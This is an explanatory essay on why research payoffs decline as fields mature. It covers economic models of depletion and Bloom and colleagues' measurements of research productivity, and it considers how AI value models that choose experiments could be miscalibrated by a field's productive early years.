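# How research payoffs fall as fields mature, and what this does to AI models that choose research directions

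## What it means for a research field to run out of easy discoveries

Research fields often yield large results in their early years, then smaller ones that take more effort. This is usually compared to picking fruit, where keeping up the same harvest takes more and more work once the fruit within reach is gone. In research, later discoveries can require more money, more computing power and energy for larger experiments, and a longer search through possible hypotheses (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*).

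Depletion is the fall in payoffs that happens because people have already made the easier or larger discoveries. A depleted field still has things to find, but the next one takes more effort, matters less, or both. Depletion isn't always permanent, because a new instrument, method or body of data can make new easy discoveries possible. This is called replenishment.

This is a problem for anyone who judges new research by old results. If a method was very productive ten years ago, its record may be a poor guide to what is left to discover. The same problem could affect AI models that learn from past experiments to predict which new ones are promising.

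### The basic terms

A household that wants a lower heating bill does research of a modest kind, and it can supply an example for each term.

A *research direction* is a line of work, such as a single method or question, that people pursue through successive experiments. For the household, sealing gaps around windows is one direction and adjusting the boiler is another.

*Payoff* is what an experiment or project yields, measured in a stated unit. The household counts dollars off the yearly bill; researchers may count accuracy points, solved problems or citations. Whether payoffs seem to have fallen can depend on the unit. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review of the economic evidence, gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort in US agriculture stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. The payoff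 held steady in bushels but fell by a third in percentage terms, from 1.5% a year when yields were about 100 bushels per acre to 1.0% when they reached about 150.

*Research productivity* is research output divided by research effort. If the first weekend of sealing gaps takes $120 off the yearly bill and the fifth takes off $10, the household's productivity in that direction has fallen to a twelfth of what it was. Economists usually measure output as the growth rate of a technology and effort as the number of *effective researchers*, which is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. This treats money spent on equipment and materials as if it were spent on salaries. In Clancy's illustration, an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when they earn $80,000, so it has 1,000 effective researchers in both years.

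The *base rate* is the share of attempted experiments that succeed in a given period. If the household tries ten fixes in its first winter and six lower the bill, the base rate for that winter is 60%. The figure depends heavily on what counts as success. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six AI models propose small experiments inspired by recent papers on language processing, each with a numerical threshold that the result had to pass. Two of the models mostly required the result to clear the threshold even after allowing for statistical error. Their sound experiments passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for two other models that rarely required this.

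A *value model* is trained on past research outcomes to estimate how promising a proposed idea, experiment or direction is. It is like an energy adviser who has seen the results of hundreds of home repairs and can estimate the value of each item on the household's to-do list.

### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who complains that a field is drying up may mean any of these:

- total progress is slowing;
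- progress per researcher is falling;
- each new idea is harder to find;
- each new idea is worth less.

People often slide from one to another, and the evidence does not slide with them.

Take a field in which ten researchers each solve four problems a year, which makes 40. Twenty years later the field has 60 researchers and each solves one problem a year, which makes 60. Progress per researcher has fallen by three quarters while total progress has risen by half. Something like this happened with computer chips, whose density kept doubling about every two years while, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate, the number of researchers behind each doubling grew more than 18-fold. Their accounting rests on one equation:

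growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Growth can hold steady while research productivity falls steeply, provided that research effort rises fast enough. Clancy argues that in technology since the 1970s, extra research effort has made up for at least part of the fall in productivity. Someone who tracks only the growth rate can therefore fail to notice for decades that easy discoveries are running out.

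A fall in progress per researcher does not show that ideas have become harder to find, because institutions might have changed for the worse. Clancy lists possible changes, including private companies' retreat from basic science, an aging scientific workforce and the growing weight of citations in judging scientists. Ideas can also become harder to find without such a fall, if researchers become better at finding them. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short forum post, makes this point and adds that growth has sped up over the long run, which suggests that skill and resources have generally outpaced difficulty.

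The difference between ideas becoming harder to find and ideas becoming less valuable is the easiest to miss, because a common way of counting ideas removes it. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever produces a fixed percentage of growth. A discovery worth half as much then counts as half an idea, so finding less valuable ideas looks the same as finding fewer ideas. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

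*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses patents as a stand-in for ideas to test separately whether ideas have become harder to find and whether they contribute less to growth. It follows US companies from 1977 to 2021. Patents per research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017, and the link between a company's patents and its growth in output per worker did not weaken. The part of company growth that patents do not account for declined. If these findings are right, growth per research dollar can fall even though ideas are neither scarcer nor less valuable, because something else in the economy is holding growth back. However, many ideas never become patents, and Fort and colleagues allow that the unpatented ones could be both more important for growth and harder to find.

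"Worth less" is also ambiguous, because an idea's effect can be small from the start or can fail to last. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, reports that the returns to research rose sharply, and infers that research results must also have become outdated faster.

Which experiment to do next depends on how much one more experiment in a given direction is likely to yield, and hardly at all on total progress. This expected yield falls if successes become rarer or smaller.

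### How early success could mislead a value model

Developers train a value model on records that pair descriptions of past ideas or experiments with their outcomes, such as a gain of two accuracy points or no gain. The model guesses the outcome from the description. A training procedure then compares the guess with the recorded outcome and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its next guess on a similar description will be closer. After many rounds, the guesses match the records fairly well, and the model can estimate the outcome of a proposal that nobody has tried. Researchers have already trained models to judge research ideas in roughly this way.

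The model learns which features go with success. For example, experiments that changed the training data may have tended to help more than experiments that changed the size of the network. The model also learns the general level of success, meaning how often experiments work and how large the gains usually are. If 60% of the records describe successes, a model with no other information will do best on those records by predicting a 60% chance of success. The level therefore comes from the *training period*, the span of years or experiments from which the examples come.

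A value model trained only on a field's productive early years may overestimate the payoff of later experiments, because an experiment proposed in the field's twentieth year can read much like one that worked in its second. An energy adviser who learned the trade in drafty old houses would make a similar mistake by quoting the same savings for a repair in a house whose windows were sealed years ago. An adviser who worked from a written list, without visiting the house, would have no way to notice.

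A model that overestimates the payoff of every proposal by the same proportion will still rank the best proposal first. But it can make bad decisions when they depend on the size of the payoff, such as how many experiments to run, when to abandon a direction, and whether to leave an old direction for a new one. The model can also rank directions in the wrong order, because some run out of easy discoveries faster than others. The direction with the most impressive early results probably attracted the most work, so it may have the least left to discover.

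A model can also overestimate the base rate of success in a field that has not aged, because researchers often keep records of what worked and discard records of what did not. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) argues for preserving the failures too, citing evidence that records of past experiments improve predictions of later ones. It also warns that better predictions alone do not guarantee more effective research.

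However, a model that can see recent results might correct itself. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI models choose experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave several models a description of an experiment and the scores of earlier experiments from the same run, then asked them to predict its score. The simplest rule, repeating the last score, had an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Because repeated runs differ by chance, no forecaster could get below about 0.21. On the trend that Jaffe and Sherburn fitted, models have closed half of the gap between these two errors. This is decent evidence that models can forecast experiments when they have fresh results. But each run lasted at most 40 hours of computing on one chip, so the result may not apply to a field where researchers have been working through the easy problems for decades.

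A value model that has learned from a field's productive early years may overestimate payoffs once the easy discoveries are gone. Tests should check whether it does and, if so, whether later results can correct it before it has misdirected much effort. They should also check whether a model that has learned from unproductive years underestimates payoffs just after a new instrument has made discoveries easy again.

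### AI systems have begun to choose experiments

The question mattered little in practice while people made all the choices. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a project in which AI agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress from the weak supervisor's performance (0%) to that of the strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

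Laboratories have a financial reason to let models make more of these choices. In TasteVal, a model designed experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a fixed AI agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test how well models choose which problems are worth solving.

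Kanke's experiment comes closer to that choice because the models had to come up with their own questions and rank them, but the results are less favorable. The models forecast the outcomes of their own proposals more accurately than the base rate alone would. A model's top-ranked experiment matched the AI auditors' top choice more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did so more often than the first experiment the model had written down.

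People were still setting the larger course of research in early 2026. Kanke cites a risk assessment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, that found no evidence that any of four leading developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, and much has happened since. METR later spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method of analysis, and METR's *Independent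 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic thinks people are still better than AI models at some judgments, including recognizing when an approach is a dead end. Researchers need that judgment when a field runs out of easy discoveries, and a model with inflated expectations would be slow to make it. As Kanke points out, such a model could run each experiment correctly and still spend a limited budget poorly.

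## Why the easiest discoveries tend to come first

Payoffs can fall as a field matures even if its researchers are as able and hardworking as ever. Economists and statisticians have modeled several ways this can happen. In some models, later successes are smaller, in others they are rarer, and in one, promising ideas multiply faster than anyone can use them.

### Searching a fixed stock

Oil exploration is a simple case because the stock is fixed and drillers can measure what they find. *A Probabilistic Model of Oil and Gas Discovery* (Kaufman, Balcer and Kruyt, 1975) models the order in which drillers discover pools of the same geological type. It assumes that pool sizes follow a lognormal distribution, in which most pools are small and a few are very large, and that a pool's chance of being discovered next equals its size divided by the combined size of all undiscovered pools. A pool ten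 times as large as another is therefore ten times as likely to be discovered next.

The same arithmetic works for a research direction that contains eight ideas: one worth 60, two worth 15 each and five worth 2 each. Together they are worth 100, so the mean idea is worth 12.5. The first search finds the largest idea 60% of the time, one of the two middling ideas 30% of the time and one of the five small ideas 10% of the time. The average value of the first find is therefore

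0.60 × 60 + 0.30 × 15 + 0.10 × 2 = 40.7

or more than three times the mean. Suppose the largest idea does come first. The seven remaining ideas are worth 40 in total, and the two middling ones make up 30 of that. The next find is then worth 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 2 = 11.75 on average, although nobody has become worse at searching.

This decline happens only if more valuable ideas are easier to find and ideas are not replaced once found. If all eight ideas were equally easy to find, the average find would be worth 12.5 at every position from first to eighth. If each idea found were replaced by a new one of the same value, the average would stay at 40.7.

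Realistic pool sizes make the decline steeper. Kaufman and colleagues simulated the process 1,000 times. With 100 pools, the first discovery was on average more than 12 times as large as the mean pool, and only the first 20 discoveries had average sizes above that mean. With 1,200 pools, the first discovery was on average more than 17 times the mean. They also assumed, but did not simulate, that a well's chance of striking oil falls as undiscovered pools make up less of what remains to be drilled. They noted that nobody had validated this assumption, and that in some areas the success rate keeps rising for a while after the first discovery.

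There is good evidence that drillers find large oil and gas fields early. Drew, Attanasi and Schuenemeyer (1988), in *Observed oil and gas field size distributions*, report that larger fields tend to come earlier than they would if drillers found fields at random. However, their analysis of the waters off Texas also shows that the record of past discoveries depends on prices and costs, because companies may not develop or report small fields that would lose money.

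The comparison with research is imperfect, because a large pool is easier to hit only because it takes up more room, which isn't true of a valuable idea. But large effects are easier to detect. A medical trial needs roughly 100 times as many patients to detect an effect one tenth as large, so strong treatments show up in small trials and weak ones are found later. Many researchers will also start with the problems that promise the most for the least work. We should therefore expect some bias toward making large discoveries early, but not that an idea's chance of discovery is exactly proportional to its value.

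### Beating the best so far

Discoveries can become rarer even when researchers find ideas in random order, if only improvements count. A new battery is of little use to anyone who already has a better one. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used this to explain why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold.

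*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) sets out in detail a model in which improvements become harder to find. Each new idea is a technique for making some product, and its quality is a random draw from a distribution that does not change. The idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier technique for that product. The first idea always does, and the second has a one-in-two chance, since either is equally likely to be the better one. By the same reasoning, the tenth idea has a one-in-ten chance, and idea number *i* has a 1/*i* chance, whatever the shape of the distribution.

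The expected number of records after *n* ideas is the sum of these chances:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

The sum is about 2.9 after 10 ideas, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000, so the first 10 ideas produce more records than the next 90. Once there are many ideas, each additional record requires the number of ideas to grow about 2.7-fold. A field with a constant number of researchers will therefore set records less and less often, and keeping the rate steady requires ever more researchers. This matches the history that Kortum wanted to explain.

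The size of a record depends on the shape of the distribution, especially its *tail*, which describes how quickly exceptional ideas become scarce. The chance of a record is not enough to determine it. Kortum shows that a constant flow of patents produces steady percentage growth only if the distribution is Pareto, a type with a thick tail. Suppose a quarter of the ideas that beat a mediocre technique are at least twice as good as it is. With a Pareto distribution, a quarter of the ideas that beat an excellent technique are also at least twice as good as that technique. Records therefore become rarer, but the percentage improvements they bring do not shrink.

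Two simplifications in the 1994 version matter when applying it to the choice of research directions. The first is that researchers cannot choose which product to work on. Kortum acknowledges that they might prefer products that have seen little progress. That would presumably soften the decline. The second is that one discovery does not help researchers find the next. Kortum suggests that discoveries could shift the whole distribution, so that later researchers draw from better ideas, and the 1997 model allows for this. How quickly new records become rarer then depends on how far the distribution shifts.

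### The idea production equation

Economists often leave the details of the search aside and summarize its results in one equation:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas, and *S* is the number of effective researchers. The constant sets the overall pace. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) represent two reasons more research may yield less than expected.

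Lambda (λ) measures duplication of effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is below 1, the same doubling raises growth by less, because some researchers do the same work at the same time. With λ at 0.5, growth rises by only 41%.

The parameter β measures depletion. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is above 0, the growth rate they can produce falls as technology advances. When technology becomes twice as advanced, keeping up the same growth rate takes twice as many researchers if β is 1 and four times as many if β is 2, assuming λ is 1. Only data on growth and research effort can show how large β is.

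When β is positive, the same researchers make smaller percentage gains as technology advances, but their absolute gains can still hold steady or grow. If β is exactly 1, they make the same absolute gain every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If β is below 1, their absolute gains grow because old ideas help them find new ones, and if β is above 1, their absolute gains shrink. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), which writes 1 − φ (phi) in place of β, uses "fishing out" only when β is above 1. Comparing papers on depletion therefore requires checking whether each one uses the term for falling percentage gains or falling absolute gains.

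If λ is 0.5, a laboratory that quadruples its staff halves its output per researcher, even if no idea has become harder to find. Output per researcher recovers if the laboratory returns to its old size. But cutting staff does not reverse depletion, which β measures, because the easy discoveries have already been made. A fall in research productivity can reflect staff growth, depletion, or both.

The equation also implies that if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of technology settles at λ/β times that rate. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, a research workforce that grows by 4% a year can sustain technological growth of 2% a year. If the workforce stops growing, technology still advances, but its growth rate falls toward zero.

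Kortum's basic model is a special case. If discoveries do not shift the distribution, his equations imply that λ is 1 and β equals the exponent that describes how thin the Pareto tail is, so research productivity falls faster when exceptional ideas are scarcer.

### When discoveries create new combinations

Each discovery in an oil field leaves one fewer to make. Ideas may be different, because a new idea can become part of others. For example, once there are light bulbs, somebody can invent headlights and desk lamps.

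*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) bases a theory of growth on combining existing ideas into new ones. Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives the example of a society that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 possible pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The society now has 149 ideas and 11,026 pairs, of which it has already tested 4,950. Testing the other 6,076 yields about 61 more ideas, the round after that yields about 109, and within a few more rounds the number of ideas grows explosively.

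The cost of testing, however, eventually limits this process. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US GDP of 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. Six rounds after the first, the example has 153 million new pairs to test. From then on, progress depends on the research budget and hardly at all on the number of untested combinations. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited mainly by the ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

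Even so, useful ideas need not become more expensive. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model so that the chance of success depends on how much researchers spend on each combination. The first dollars spent on a combination raise that chance the most, so having more combinations to choose from never makes research less effective. As knowledge accumulates, the expected cost of a useful idea falls or stays level, and it approaches a fixed minimum. In terms of the idea production equation, there is no depletion in the long run.

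That result assumes that the same share of combinations is useful at every stage. Weitzman also considered what happens without this assumption. Growth can stop if combining ideas becomes harder over time, and it can become explosive if combining them becomes easier. Counting useful ideas also ignores how good they are. As Clancy's essay points out, the light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than a candle, not because it gave people a second source of light.

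Jones brings together Weitzman's model of combining ideas and Kortum's model of searching for the best one. Ideas are recipes, and each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so *N* ingredients make 2^*N* possible recipes. The quality of each recipe is a random draw, as in Kortum's model, but from a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve. With a thin tail, improvements become rare extremely fast. On a standard bell curve centered at 0, a researcher whose best recipe has a quality of 0 needs two draws on average to beat it. Beating a quality of 1 takes about six draws, and beating a quality of 5 takes more than 3 million.

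But the number of recipes also grows extremely fast. With 22 ingredients, there are over 4 million recipes, enough to expect at least one with a quality above 5. Finding one above 10 takes more than 10^23 recipes, which 77 ingredients can supply. This growth roughly offsets the scarcity of good recipes, so quality can grow at a steady percentage rate if the number of ingredients does. That still requires a growing number of researchers, so combining ingredients does not eliminate depletion in this model. If each researcher adds ingredients at a constant rate, β is 1 when quality follows an exponential distribution, a common thin-tailed one, and 2 when it follows a bell curve.

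Jones's model and Kortum's lead to the same kind of equation, so they cannot be distinguished using data on growth and research effort, but they might be using counts of new ideas. Kortum's model implies a constant flow of records. Jones's implies a rising flow, because each record is a smaller percentage improvement, so steady growth needs more of them. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model, but they received 186,000 in 2019. Changes in patent law may explain part of that increase. However, a separate count of breakthrough patents, which are unlike earlier patents and closely related to later ones, also rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, although it was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980. The evidence leans toward Jones's model, but no one has a reliable measure of ideas.

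A more serious objection is that Jones's model leaves out the cost of search. Its researchers learn the quality of every recipe that their ingredients can make, and the number of recipes doubles with each new ingredient. Clancy argues that if researchers had to pay to test each recipe, progress would slow, because research budgets cannot grow as fast as the number of recipes. Jones replies that people can discard most bad combinations at a glance, much as chess grandmasters find good moves without examining every line of play. This is plausible for chicken ice cream, an example Jones credits to the economist George Akerlof, but less plausible for a drug whose side effects appear only in a large trial.

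Whether good ideas run short depends on how the share of untried ideas worth having changes as discoveries accumulate. Weitzman's main case assumes this share stays constant, so good ideas never run short. In the other models the share falls, and a huge number of possible combinations doesn't make up for this unless researchers can find the good ones with little effort. If quality also has an upper limit, progress levels off, as in S-shaped curves of progress within a single research direction.

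### What the first finds predict

Anyone who extrapolates from a field's first finds, whether a person or a value model, makes a different error under each of these models.

When large finds tend to come first, extrapolating from them overestimates later ones. In the example of eight ideas, someone who saw the idea worth 60 and expected another like it would overestimate the next one by a factor of five. More data of the same kind does not correct the error. Kaufman and colleagues warn against treating discoveries as a random sample, because discovered pools look larger than the population they came from and undiscovered pools are smaller. Sinding-Larsen, Lillestøl and Hood (2012), in *Distributions with Beta properties as a model for the parent size distribution*, likewise consider the sizes of past discoveries usually unsuitable for predicting what remains.

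Forecasters can correct for this by modeling how the discoveries were made, but even specialists do not always do so. *Has the Largest Field Been Discovered Yet?* (Schuenemeyer, Kaufman and Faith, 2016) examined forecasting systems used by the Canadian and US governments. A central procedure in both dropped the assumption that a pool's chance of being found is proportional to its size. Restoring that assumption substantially changed the forecast number and size of the remaining pools.

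In Kortum's model, early results can be used to predict the percentage size of later improvements, but not how often they occur. About 29% of the first 10 ideas set a record, compared with 2.5% of the next 90. A forecaster who assumed the early rate would continue would overestimate the number of records among the next 90 ideas nearly twelvefold.

Jones's model reverses this. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so the best of the new recipes has a one-in-two chance of beating the best of the old ones, however many ingredients came before. An early estimate of the success rate per ingredient therefore stays accurate, but the typical improvement shrinks as a percentage of what researchers already have. With an exponential distribution, the average improvement stays constant in absolute terms, so a forecast in accuracy points would still be right, while a forecast in percentages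 would be too high.

With Weitzman's combinations, extrapolation can err in the opposite direction and predict too few new ideas. The success rate stays at 1% in the example, but someone who saw 49 new ideas in one round and 61 in the next might then expect 73, when the true number is 109. Such underestimates can persist for a very long time. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar model to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their account, people have been combining and modifying earlier goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and this was bound to produce a long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff. For nearly all of that time, anyone extrapolating from past progress would have expected very little progress in the future.

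## How research productivity is measured and what it shows

How fast payoffs fall in practice has to be measured, because it cannot be worked out from models of search. The best-known attempt is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Bloom and colleagues published in final form in 2020. They measured research productivity in many fields to check whether it stays constant, as many economic models assume, and found that it fell steeply in almost every case.

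### Counting researchers by their wages

Bloom and colleagues counted effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of US men with at least four years of college, which they used as the wage. This roughly adjusts for ability. If a field has already hired its best people and takes on weaker ones at lower pay, the newcomers add less to the count.

One weakness is that the average graduate may have become less exceptional as more people went to college. If so, the average graduate's wage rose too slowly, and dividing research spending by it exaggerates the growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of the wage and got similar results.

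### The chip calculation

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in computer chips by the number of transistors on a processor, which has doubled about every two years since 1971. They compounded growth continuously, so a doubling every two years is a growth rate of ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 35% a year. For effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wage. The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If the number in 1971 is set to 1, research productivity in the two years is

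1971: 35 ÷ 1 = 35

2014: 35 ÷ 18 = 1.9

Research productivity in raising chip density fell 18-fold in 43 years, which is about 6.8% a year, or a halving roughly every ten years. Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, and each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

The size of the fall depends on whose spending counts. Companies such as IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to processors, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each company's research was relevant. Their alternative estimates for the industry range from an 8-fold to a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, which is misleading because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Any study that misses a field's early researchers will make the same error, overstating the growth in research effort and therefore the fall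 in research productivity.

The technologist Henry Kressel agrees that doubling transistor density has become harder but considers density too narrow a measure of progress, according to Clancy's review for the OECD. Much chip research now aims at other improvements, such as energy efficiency. If he is right, the 18-fold figure is too high, because it counts the researchers who work on saving energy but not the energy they save.

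### Crops, medicine and companies

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled in the US between 1960 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues estimate that between 1969 and 2009 the number of effective researchers improving corn seed rose 23-fold. Yield growth also slowed, so research productivity fell 52-fold. It fell 19-fold for soybeans, 12-fold for wheat and 4-fold for cotton.

These figures leave out research on pesticides and herbicides, which also raises yields. Including it shrinks the fall in research productivity for corn from 52-fold to 12-fold, and turns the fall for cotton into a rise. The broader count seems fairer, since the yields come from farms that have weeds and insects. Research productivity falls for the other three crops under either count, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

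For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved instead of percentage growth, because US life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, which makes each decade's gain a smaller percentage than the last. For cancer, they multiplied the percentage fall in the death rate by the share of all deaths due to cancer and by the years of life a typical victim loses. Data on research spending for each disease are hard to obtain, so they measured effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials.

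In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, it was just over one year. Research productivity per trial fell about 5-fold for cancer as a whole between 1975 and 2006, 23-fold for breast cancer over the same years, and 25-fold for heart disease between 1968 and 2011. When all publications are counted instead of only trials, productivity for cancer as a whole fell only 1.2-fold. The number of cancer trials grew four times as much as the number of cancer publications, so part of the steeper fall may reflect a shift toward running trials.

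Research productivity in cancer also rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell. Someone who learned from the first ten years of that record would have expected payoffs to keep improving.

The number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend, although research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014.

To check whether these cases were typical, Bloom and colleagues divided each publicly traded company's growth by its research effort. Among the 469 companies they could follow over three decades, research productivity measured by sales fell ninefold on average, and it fell in 88% of the companies. This evidence is weaker than the case studies because sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas, and young companies usually slow down as they become large. Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a company's sales shrank. When they included such companies and counted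 their growth as 1% a year, the average fall was still nearly eightfold.

### The whole economy

Research productivity could fall in every existing field without falling in the economy as a whole. Engineers who have exhausted the possibilities of steam can move to electricity, and their successors to semiconductors.

Bloom and colleagues measured economic growth using *total factor productivity*, the part of economic output that the amount of labor and capital does not explain. They compared this growth with investment in research and other creative work, such as software, books and films. Since the 1930s, the number of effective researchers in the US has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two in that fall, and rising effort for the rest. Research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so the US has had to double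 its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

New fields have therefore not made up for declining returns in old ones. Researchers who create new kinds of product could still be as productive as ever if all the additional researchers went into improving existing products, but Bloom and colleagues think this is unlikely. It is hard to see why the number of people creating new kinds of product would stay constant as the population grows, when that work is so rewarding.

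### Why a fast fall need not mean a high beta

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips improved far more quickly. The explanation lies in β, which measures depletion in the idea production equation. It is the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% of technological progress:

β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of the technology

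For chips, this is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5.3% a year while technology grew by only about 1.6%, which gives a β of 3.4. The 2017 version of the paper gives these values:

| Case | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 |
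| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | −7.3% | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | −4.4% | 3.8 |
| Cotton, seed research only | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Wheat, seed research only | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | −3.3% | 3.7 |
| Companies, by sales, over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| Companies, by stock market value | −9.2% | 0.9 |
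| Companies, by employment | −14.5% | 1.8 |
| Companies, by sales per worker | −4.5% | 1.1 |

There is no β for medicine, because its output is not a growth rate.

Chips have the lowest positive β in the table. Each step of progress made the next only slightly harder, but the industry took a great many steps. Bloom and colleagues suggest that because nearly every industry uses chips, demand for better ones drew researchers into the field faster than into any other part of the economy. When a technology grows at a steady rate, research productivity must fall exactly as fast as research effort rises, whatever β is.

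As technology improves, sustaining the same growth rate takes more researchers, and beta measures how many more. The number needed rises by about 15% when chip density doubles, but becomes more than ten times as large when the technology level of the whole economy doubles.

The yearly fall in research productivity is therefore a poor basis for a forecast if the amount of research changes. If the number of chip researchers stopped growing, progress would slow, and research productivity would fall by less than 6.8% a year. A value model that had learned only how payoffs changed from year to year would still predict the faster fall. The progress already made in a research direction would probably predict its payoffs better than the date would.

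These values of β rest on two strong assumptions. The first is that researchers do not duplicate each other's work, so λ in the idea production equation is 1. When Bloom and colleagues set λ to 0.75, the yearly fall in research productivity shrank from 6.8% to 5.1% for chips and from 5.3% to 4.1% for the economy. The second is that past progress caused the whole fall. If research institutions also became worse, the true β is lower.

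### Percentages or equal steps?

Bloom and colleagues measure output as a growth rate, so a team that adds one bushel per acre to a high yield counts as less productive than a team that added one bushel to a low yield. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the 2017 paper, argues that we don't have to use a growth rate as the benchmark.

Research productivity for chips fell when measured by percentage growth in transistors per processor, but rose when measured by the number of transistors added. By 2014 a processor had about three million times as many transistors as in 1971, and the number was still growing by the same percentage, so each year's increase was also about three million times as large. There were 18 times as many researchers, so each one added about 165,000 times as many transistors per year.

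The other results are more robust. Each researcher's absolute gains also shrank in the economy and in every crop except cotton under the broader count, because β is well above 1 in those cases. Technology in the US economy grew roughly threefold over the period, so measuring absolute gains reduces the 41-fold fall to about 14-fold. On three of the four company measures, β is close to 1, so absolute gains per researcher held roughly steady.

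Bloom and colleagues defend using percentages because the claim they are testing, that a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, is itself about percentages. They also point to the steady flow of US patents for most of the twentieth century, but patenting rose sharply after 1985, which weakens this argument. Their medical results are a better defense, because they counted years of life and new drugs in absolute terms and still found a fall in research productivity.

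Measuring progress in equal absolute steps is not obviously fairer than measuring it in percentages. A thousand extra transistors on a chip would have been a major advance in 1971 but would go unnoticed today. The right unit depends on what people want from the technology.

### Agreement about growth, disagreement about ideas

Researchers disagree much less about the basic pattern than about its cause. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* concludes that technological improvements take more and more research effort across many fields. Ritter's *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (2026) reports the same for the US economy. Growth in GDP per person averaged about 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973, 2% from 1974 to 1999 and 1.4% since 2000, while the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s.

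Ritter calls this fall in research productivity a slowdown of science. Possible causes include scarcer ideas, poor funding institutions, and markets that fail to use discoveries.

Research can still be a good investment when its productivity is falling. Ritter cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar of federal nondefense research adds between $2 and $5 to GDP over three decades. If productivity starts high, it can fall a long way before the next project stops being worth its cost.

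### Do patents measure ideas?

Researchers need a measure of ideas that does not depend on growth to find out whether ideas themselves have become scarcer. Fort and colleagues used patents and found that patents per research dollar had risen.

They also found that a given percentage increase in a company's research brought at least as large a percentage increase in patents as before. But companies late in the period grew more slowly, on average, than companies early in the period whose patenting had grown equally fast.

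The magazine Asterisk, citing a 2025 version of the study, reports that the average company's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50% after 1977. The ratio varies so much that Fort and colleagues cannot be sure it truly rose, but they can be more confident that it did not collapse.

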